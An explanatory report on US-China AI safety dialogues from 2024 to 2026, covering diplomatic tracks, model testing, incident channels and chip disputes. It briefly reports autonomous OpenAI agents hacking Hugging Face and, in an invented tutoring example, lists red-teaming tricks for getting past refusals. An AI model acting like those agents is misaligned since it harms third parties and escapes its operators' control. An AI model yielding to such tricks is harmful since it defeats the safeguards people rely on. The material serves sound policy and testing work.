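# US-China AI safety dialogues: what they have covered on model testing, red-teaming, shared practice and biosecurity

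## The kinds of dialogue and the basics of AI safety testing

US-China AI safety dialogues are meetings at which American and Chinese officials, scientists and policy experts discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and ways to reduce them. Some are talks between the two governments, which met in Geneva in 2024, let the channel lapse, and agreed in 2026 to start again. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Others are private gatherings of researchers and former officials. One of these, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in 2019.

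The two countries are rivals in building frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. But a model built in one country can harm people in the other. A criminal gang in a third country could use an American model to break into a Chinese hospital's computers, or a Chinese model to break into an American hospital's. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a longtime participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries fear non-state actors will get such capabilities and use them for hacking or biological weapons. By his account, the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

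Testing is one area where that interest is practical. Testers in both countries have to find out what a new model can do before its release, and their methods are still new. A team that finds that a test gives misleading scores could save its foreign counterparts months of work by telling them. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

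Both sides also have reasons to hold back. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI. Former US officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That is a reason for Americans to attend, and presumably for their Chinese counterparts to be careful about what they say.

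### Track 1, track 1.5 and track 2

Diplomats classify meetings of this kind by who takes part. According to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "track two diplomacy" in the early 1980s for unofficial meetings between influential people from different sides of a conflict. Track 1 is ordinary diplomacy between governments, and track 1.5 mixes tracks 1 and 2.

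Only track 1 dialogues carry authority, because governments can order an agency to share test results and can open an incident channel, a direct line for warning the other side of a serious AI accident. These dialogues are also less flexible, since officials speak from agreed positions and their words may count as national policy. Officials have little time as well. Edelman, who has served in the US government, said that they cannot sit through hundred-hour dialogues or write fifty-page studies of every element, so they rely on outside experts for both.

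At a track 1.5 meeting, officials sit beside private experts and take part in a personal capacity, and the meeting's conclusions have no official weight. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), explains that officials can then go beyond their talking points and try out "trial balloon" ideas before these enter the official process. The US and China held one such dialogue, on nuclear weapons, from 2004 to 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. It brought serving officials and military officers together with retired ones and think-tank experts. A more recent series held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Participants included Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, and the agenda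 included cooperation on AI.

Track 2 dialogues exclude serving officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that the whole point is candid discussion that might not be possible at the official level. Governments keep what Edelman called "total deniability". They can adopt all or part of an idea the experts have worked out, or reject it. Organisers often protect the participants too. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommend keeping who said what confidential so that people can speak freely.

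Confidential talks can still lead to a public text. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing and then issued the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The discussion was the eighth round of that dialogue. Despite its title, the agreement commits only its signatories, who were former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry.

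The weakness of track 2 is that its ideas don't influence policy unless someone brings them to government. USIP finds that unofficial dialogues work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process. But too close a connection also causes problems, since some governments have complained that track 2 groups intrude on official policy-making.

In US-China talks, the line between private and official is also less clear on the Chinese side. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than the American participants. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading model developer with state funding that they describe as a quasi-government organisation. These ties may limit what a Chinese scientist can say, but they may also make the scientist's remarks more informative if an American listener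 can tell a personal opinion from an official hint. Soviet participants in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, were likewise closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

### How testers examine a model

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's dangerous capabilities or its behavior. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do at its best. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusal, filtering or account checks, and a safeguard test checks whether it works. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the weaknesses.

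An invented case shows the difference without any dangerous content. A school wants a chatbot that tutors pupils in algebra but never hands over a finished answer. Its testers start with a capability evaluation, to learn whether the underlying model can solve the problems at all. They need four things:

- a question set, here 200 algebra problems that have never appeared online, because a model may have memorised published ones during training;
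- a way of eliciting answers, which includes the wording of the request, the tools the model may use and the number of tries it gets;
- a grader, here a program that checks each final answer against a key (for an essay or a plan, the testers would need human experts, or a second model with written marking rules);
- a threshold, which the school fixes in advance: if the model solves 80% of the problems, the tutor needs safeguards.

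Suppose the testers paste in each problem, take the first reply, and find that the model solves 116 of the 200, or 58%. They then let it use a calculator, tell it to work step by step, and count a problem as solved if any of three tries succeeds. Now it solves 184, or 92%. The same model falls well below the threshold with the first method and well above it with the second. Two laboratories can therefore publish conflicting results about one model without either making an arithmetical mistake, so a score from abroad is of little use without a description of how the testers got it. Refusals can also distort the result, because a version of the model that already declines to give answers will score close to zero and look incapable.

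The school next trains the tutor to refuse, adds a filter that blocks finished answers, and runs a safeguard test. The testers send in the same 200 problems, worded as pupils would word them, and the grader looks for leaked answers. They also send ordinary requests for hints, to check that the tutor is still useful and doesn't simply refuse everything. Suppose the school will accept leaks in at most 1% of requests, and the testers see none in 200. The true rate could still be above 1%. If it were 1.5%, the testers would still see no leaks in 200 requests about one time in twenty, because 0.985 to the 200th power is roughly 0.05. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, they would need about 300 clean replies in a row.

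In red-teaming, testers improvise instead of following a fixed list of questions. They play the determined pupil, claiming to be a teacher checking the answer key, asking for a story whose hero solves the equation, breaking the problem into innocent-looking steps, or switching to another language. If a trick works, the developer can fix the weakness and add the trick to the next safeguard test. A week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that the safeguards hold, because a more skilled or more patient team might have succeeded. Testers working in Chinese could well find weaknesses that testers working in English would miss, and vice versa, which is one reason for the two countries to share findings.

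When a test covers hacking or biology instead of algebra, the questions and the successful tricks are themselves sensitive. Testers can more safely describe their method to a foreign colleague than share those questions and tricks.

### What counts as a best practice

In these talks a "best practice" is a routine that experts recommend and that developers or governments can adopt without waiting for a treaty. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, take five from a 2023 survey of experts, all of which had strong support:

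- assessing a powerful model's risks before release;
- evaluating it for dangerous capabilities, such as a talent for manipulation;
- having outsiders audit it;
- having outside teams red-team it;
- restricting it after release, for instance by limiting who may use it or whether it can reach the internet.

Guest and colleagues add better monitoring of AI safety incidents, which would fall to policymakers more than to companies.

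Two delegations can agree on such a list and still mean different things by it. For example, "testing before release" doesn't specify who tests, how long they get, or what happens if the result is bad. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the government encourages developers of the most capable models to give it up to 30 days of access before release, but a developer may decline. A lack of shared definitions is another obstacle. According to Brookings (2025), the Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that it kept them from understanding each other precisely. They wrote a joint glossary, which came out in August 2024.

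*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, from the University of Oxford, recommends different topics for different tracks. The two governments would discuss how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. Governments and companies together would explore technical standards for adversarial testing, a near synonym of red-teaming, perhaps through existing international standards bodies. Track 2 meetings would discuss newer approaches to safety.

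### Why open-weight models matter to both countries

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can filter replies, watch for suspicious accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

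In the school's case, a pupil with a downloaded copy of the model could leave out the filter and retrain the copy until it stopped refusing. This would remove the safeguards without changing the 92%. For an open-weight model, a capability evaluation before release therefore matters more than a test of the model's refusals. The developer has only one chance to do this evaluation, because nobody can recall copies already on other people's machines.

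National borders give little protection from the risks of AI models. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department used its export rules to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, over fears that adversaries would "jailbreak" it, or trick it past its safeguards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the order may have pushed other countries towards Chinese open-source models, which such measures cannot restrict. If a laboratory in China or the United States releases an open-weight model without careful testing, people in the other country bear part of the risk. The survey that Guest and Williams draw on included "no unsafe open-sourcing" among its best practices.

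Open weights make outside testing easier. An American institute can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it without asking anyone, but a Chinese institute would need the developer's help to examine a closed American model in comparable depth. Chinese researchers have argued that meaningful safety assessment requires access to the systems being tested, and Asia Society notes that Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

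### The institutions

The main US testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements and has no power to stop a release.

China has no single equivalent to foreign AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that appeared in February 2025, acts as their counterpart. The network does not test models, but several of its members do. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in July 2025, co-written with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that Asia Society calls the most active track 2 connector between the two countries' safety communities. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance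 (Beijing-AISI), led by the scientist Zeng Yi, was founded in February 2025 and is also building up its ability to evaluate models. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) works on policy. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the talks that the two institutions began in 2019 and have held in neutral countries.

None of these bodies can commit its government. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that in both countries the people who know most about testing models lack political power, and the officials who have that power lack the means to test. Choosing counterparts is harder still because the American body is an agency and the Chinese one is a network. Asia Society also reports that, as of mid-2026, US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even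 at international meetings that both attended.

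## The government talks, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have seldom met to discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and in New York in September 2026, under President Donald Trump. They planned another session for November 2026, at which Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test models.

### Geneva, May 2024

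Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in California in November 2023, and their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. Officials first used the channel in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The delegations came from different parts of government. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs took the lead, although other agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI governance. Four agencies supported it:

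- the Ministry of Science and Technology;
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning;
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. A polite meeting could be enough for Beijing's purpose, but Washington's required the delegations to discuss technical matters, including testing.

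Afterwards each government published a readout, or summary, of the meeting. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both signalled that they wanted to continue. The Americans said that keeping channels open on AI risk and safety was part of managing competition responsibly, and the Chinese said they would keep carrying out what the two leaders had agreed in California.

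American officials also said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. They gave no details, but according to Geopolitechs, they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Chinese officials said they had objected strongly to US restrictions on China's AI sector, including export controls on the advanced chips that developers use to train large models.

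The two sides also disagreed about who should make rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, with rules and standards based on broad consensus among countries. The Americans didn't endorse that, and seemed wary of the very words "rules" and "standards". Their wariness would matter in any later talks on testing, since a test that two countries agree to use is a kind of standard.

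The meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules, and no publicly visible change for people who test models. Geopolitechs still considers it a meaningful step, because relations were tense and AI had become one of the most sensitive issues between the two countries.

No second round followed. In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject, and noted the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems (Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The change of president explains only part of the gap, because Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva. Judging by the complaints in the two readouts, another reason may be that China wanted relief from chip controls, which Washington was unlikely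 to offer in return for a conversation about safety. Many people expected Trump to restart the dialogue when he returned to office in January 2025, but by Geopolitechs' account, his government was lukewarm about it, and the two sides negotiated over chips and computing power instead.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one agreement about AI before Biden left office. At their last meeting, during the November 2024 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, they agreed to preserve "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

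The wording covers only the decision to use a weapon, so either military could still use AI to interpret satellite images or to warn of an incoming attack. The sentence also includes no way for either side to check what the other does.

Those limits probably made agreement easier. Neither leader had to disclose a model, a test or any code, and neither is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision anyway. An exchange about model testing requires more, because at least one side has to share technical knowledge that the other lacks.

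### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit of May 2026

The subject came up again when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. In a CNBC interview, Bessent said that the leading American models were becoming more powerful very quickly. His first example was Anthropic's Mythos, which he called a "step function jump", meaning a sudden rise. He expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He then announced that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking".

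Geopolitechs asked in the title of an earlier article whether Mythos had revived the talks. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. Bessent mentioned the model and the talks in the same answer but did not say that one had led to the other. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails during the same trip, he talked about power plants, new medicines and the American lead. One can safely conclude only that Mythos helped persuade the Treasury that the strongest models would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

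Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lawder reported the same plan from the summit on 14 May. These practices would presumably include protecting model weights from theft, checking who opens an account, and watching for suspicious use. They restrict access to models, and a government could adopt all of them without learning anything about how its rival evaluates a model.

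The aim also fits closed models better than open-weight ones. Several Chinese developers rely on open-weight releases, which Bessent didn't address in the interview. He told CNBC that everything American companies had done with the government on safety was voluntary, so he couldn't promise much on their behalf.

Trump was less committed than his Treasury secretary. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails and that something might come of it. He added that guardrails were hard to propose while the two countries were competing, and that "it does not really work that way too much".

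Beijing was the first to announce a formal result. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Geopolitechs noted that the White House had made no formal announcement by then, and that the American account came only from two television interviews. Four months later, Lim and Kok wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the leaders had discussed the idea in May but had not formalised it.

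According to Lawder, Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July (summarised in Asia Times, 2026). Both explanations are self-serving, and neither comes with evidence about the other government's reasoning.

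### New York, September 2026

By 21 July the two governments were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. The agenda was to include the risks of frontier models and tensions over the race to build them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In early September two people who knew of the plans said the talks would be the first official ones in Trump's second term to deal only with AI, and that Bessent would lead the American side (Chen, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026).

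The meeting ended up covering both trade and AI. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The Chinese state news agency described the day as a consultation on economic and trade issues and ended its report with one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was part of the eighth round of those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

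So the subject had moved from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written before the teams were final, gives the practical reason that, after many rounds of tariff talks, the trade teams had the most regular and stable line of communication between the two governments. It also predicted that the new setting would shift the talks towards export controls and other matters close to trade.

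The advantage of that setting for AI safety is that Bessent and He have far more authority than the officials who went to Geneva, and that they meet often. But neither runs a laboratory that tests models, and the only other participant Xinhua named was Greer, a trade official. Trade negotiators are also used to treating every item as something to exchange. If a dispute over tariffs or chips stopped the trade consultations, the AI talks could well stop too.

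Neither Xinhua nor the commerce ministry gave any detail of what the two teams said about AI. But Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed, that the next meeting might take place in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how it would work. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the meeting was a success simply because both sides had committed to another one. He expected substance only after they had built some trust, and thought harder subjects, such as the use of AI in weapons, could wait until then.

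### The Washington summit: two texts compared

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. In public, Xi asked for AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times (2026), *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*). In the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan (2026), *'Always under human control': Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*). The Americans had raised misuse at Geneva as a complaint, partly about China. Xi now presented preventing it as a shared task, but did not say whose misuse he meant.

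Within two days, both governments had published the results. The White House released a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes it on the main points. The Chinese foreign ministry issued a one-page statement. An Associated Press reporter found it light on details and paraphrased it in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two texts compare as follows.

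| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| The dialogue | The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", already established | A dialogue specifically on AI |
| Its scope | An exchange of views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Related risks and benefits |
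| Next meeting | By November 2026 | Scheduled for November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |

The texts agree on the essentials and differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported this. Chinese accounts in English continued to use "AI", including Xinhua's report of the next summit in November.

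The choice of words could affect what the dialogue covers. In technical usage, "superintelligence" usually means a machine that far surpasses humans at nearly everything, and a dialogue about such machines might leave out the models that criminals can misuse today. The White House presumably intended no such limit, since Trump uses "SI" for the whole field. Still, the fact sheet gives no definition, and a shared one would help two officials decide whether an event is an "SI incident" or an "AI-related incident".

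The two governments' accounts also differ in a smaller way, over what the incident channel is for. The White House placed the discussion of risks and benefits in the dialogue and listed the incident channel separately. In the Associated Press paraphrase of the Chinese statement, the incident mechanism seems to host that discussion too. The paraphrase may have created this difference by condensing a short text. If it reflects the original, Beijing had in mind a forum for regular talks rather than something closer to a hotline, as Washington did.

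The two sides were consistent on dates. The White House referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that it counted New York as the first. Bessent's estimate of two months pointed to the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

Washington also set a limit on where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected "a globalist scheme of control". This repeated the disagreement from Geneva in stronger language. His position didn't rule out the two countries exchanging test methods, but it would make American officials cautious about any common standard that the UN might later take up.

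Outside observers thought the results modest, and the Associated Press reported no major breakthrough. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw more value in the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms, because they might keep relations between the two countries stable beyond the leaders' personal diplomacy. The two countries agreed on such contacts in several areas, including AI, and also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

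### Bessent's promise on testing

In late October officials were discussing whether cooperation on AI could come out of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

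This went beyond what he had said in May, when "best practices" meant ways to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. The phrase now covered the tests that developers and governments run on a model before outsiders can use it. The new statement came closer than any other official statement since 2023 to a plan for American and Chinese testers to learn from each other.

Bessent described the exchange of practices only as something "we also expect", and in the remarks reported he named no agency that would present its methods, no type of test and no document. The exchange could be anything from CAISI's staff explaining to Chinese colleagues how they elicit a model's best performance to the two delegations reading short statements on why testing is important. Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

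Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, gave Chinese viewers a slightly different version of the promise in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). According to its summary, the American side hoped to build a channel with China for reporting risks and to exchange *guifan* for testing large models. *Guifan* can mean norms, standards or specifications, all of which sound more formal than "best practices". The summary also did not mention that the tests should come before release. Phoenix TV was reporting a speech, not translating an agreement, so its wording is not binding, but it shows how easily the two sides could come to the talks with different ideas of what they were supposed to bring.

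### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account includes no comments from Trump on AI and does not mention the incident channel or testing.

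Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails, but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he spoke against strict AI regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders in its headline, much as The Business Times had in September.

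After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent made a more definite claim. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it may also be weaker. A person can be "involved" in a decision by approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds, whereas "human control" suggests that the person could refuse it and would have reason to. In the Chinese account, Xi's sentence about human control referred to AI in general, not military AI specifically. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen's *Trump and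 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

The Xinhua account and the reported remarks of Trump and Bessent concern what the two leaders said to each other. They do not show whether officials held the November session of the dialogue, who would have attended it, or whether either side shared anything about its tests. The leaders' one-hour meeting also covered trade, Taiwan and energy, so any comparison of methods by testers or their superiors would have taken place separately.

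A clear public record would give the date of the session, the agencies present and a list of the documents each side handed over, at least by title. On trade, China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. A similar announcement about the AI dialogue would reveal nothing sensitive.

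From May to November 2026, the firmly documented events are the AI session in New York and the leaders' conversations at three summits. Officials also announced a protocol against misuse in May, an incident channel in September, and an exchange on testing and a rule for military decisions in November. These announcements show what officials intended or said they had agreed. Showing that anyone carried out these plans would take different evidence, such as a named contact point, a published protocol, or a test that one country changed after hearing from the other.

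### The incident channel

The incident channel has the most obvious use of the items from the Washington summit. If an AI system made in one country caused serious damage in the other, the victims might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message could prevent that mistake. Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for managing AI crises. He thinks the two sides can use it without strategic trust, as long as they recognize that they are vulnerable to the same things.

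It is unclear what would trigger an alert, because officials have described the threshold in several ways. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The fact sheet refers to "SI incidents", and in his November speech he said "serious incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. On that reading, the country where the model was made has to give the alert, not the country that suffers the damage. Phoenix TV's phrase, a channel for reporting risks, is broader and could include a danger discovered in a test before any harm has occurred.

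An incident in July 2026 shows why the wording matters. A swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. If the channel had existed, an official applying the national-security test might have decided not to report the hack, because the target was a company and not a government. An official applying the test of seriousness might have sent a warning within hours, because developers in many countries use the platform. It is also unclear whether the White House would have had to report a breach of a Chinese company's servers before it knew whether the agents had taken anything.

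As of 17 November, public statements did not identify who would operate the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. The choice of office would affect how well the channel works. The Treasury arranged it but doesn't monitor AI models. CAISI understands the models but has no power over the companies or the military. On the Chinese side, the trade team, the foreign ministry and the internet regulator could each claim the job. A message that reaches the wrong office at night may be of no use until morning, and earlier US-China hotlines have gone unanswered in a crisis.

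A third gap, perhaps the most important one for testers, is that the two governments have published nothing on how much they must disclose after an alert, how fast, or what they may do with the information. The receiving side will want to know which model was involved, what it did and whether it is still running. The sending side may not want to answer, because a full technical description could reveal a weakness in its own systems or a way to repeat the attack.

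The governments may depend on private companies for information about incidents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had the records of what its agents did, and the US government would have needed the company to share them. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the channel would be an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but he doubts the governments would use it effectively. Lim and Kok identify the private sector as a missing element. Unless companies are required to report incidents to their own government, that government could have a working channel but no information to share through it.

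Researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Sun suggests that the two sides name contact points, agree on a classification of incidents and write down emergency procedures, which would help them establish facts and intentions early. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for technical information only. It would cover shared dangers, such as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control over a system and theft by third parties. If one government clearly attacked the other with AI, they would deal with it elsewhere. Officials would also use the channel for ordinary messages between emergencies, so that the people on both ends knew each other and the equipment worked.

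Godek and Elmgren also stress routine in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a standing dialogue that draws on experience with the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see some practical or strategic value in it.

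These designs are plausible because they require little trust from either government. Their weakness is that they are voluntary, so they work worst after a disaster, when they are most needed. An official whose country's model has just caused one will be under pressure to find out more before admitting anything. The routine messages that Logogram proposes might reduce that reluctance, and they could include news about testing. For example, one side could warn the other that a common test had failed to detect a dangerous behavior, before the behavior caused an incident.

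### Pressure from chip controls and accusations of copying

The talks took place during a dispute about the technology itself, and each round came shortly before or after a new American measure or accusation. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

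The method at issue is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. This matters for cooperation on testing because a thorough safety evaluation also involves sending many questions to someone else's model and keeping the answers. An American company searching its records for distillers might have trouble telling a Chinese safety tester from a Chinese competitor unless the tester had announced the work in advance. George Chen thought that distillation, like weapons, was a subject for later meetings.

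Chips caused friction in November, as they had in Geneva. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips from companies such as Nvidia (BigGo Finance). American officials see such controls as a way to keep their lead, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back and have objected to measures in the name of safety that might do the same.

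Some American arguments for safety give Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called for a slowdown in AI development to allow more work on safety. He also warned of "grave danger", for America and everyone else, if China took the lead. A Chinese official who read this could wonder whether an American proposal for stricter testing was meant to make models safer or to delay Chinese models.

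None of this stopped the meetings. The New York session went ahead 12 days after the accusations, and the Shenzhen summit three days after the chip announcement. The pressure more likely affected what the delegations were willing to offer. An alert system takes little to set up and reveals little, so the US could propose one while accusing Chinese companies of theft. It is harder for the US to share detailed knowledge of how to test frontier models with a government that its own agencies have just accused of tolerating the copying of such models.

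The AI talks are now part of the trade negotiations, which have a deadline because the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

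## Unofficial policy dialogues: Brookings-Tsinghua and others

Official talks lapsed after Geneva, but private experts from the two countries kept meeting. Their best-documented dialogue is between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), it had reached its 14th round by June 2026.

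### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue began in October 2019 and covers AI in national security. The South China Morning Post named its leaders as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a former commander of US forces in Afghanistan who was then president of Brookings. More recently, Edelman and Ryan Hass, a China specialist who has also served in the US government, have spoken publicly for the American side, and Xiao Qian of CISS for the Chinese side. Brookings calls the participants "national security technology experts", so they probably know more about military planning than about testing chatbots. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue.

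The two teams moved their meetings online during the pandemic, and their members have stayed much the same from round to round. Guest and colleagues see a trade-off in keeping the same members, because people who meet repeatedly form stronger relationships, but bringing in newcomers would mean more people know someone on the other side.

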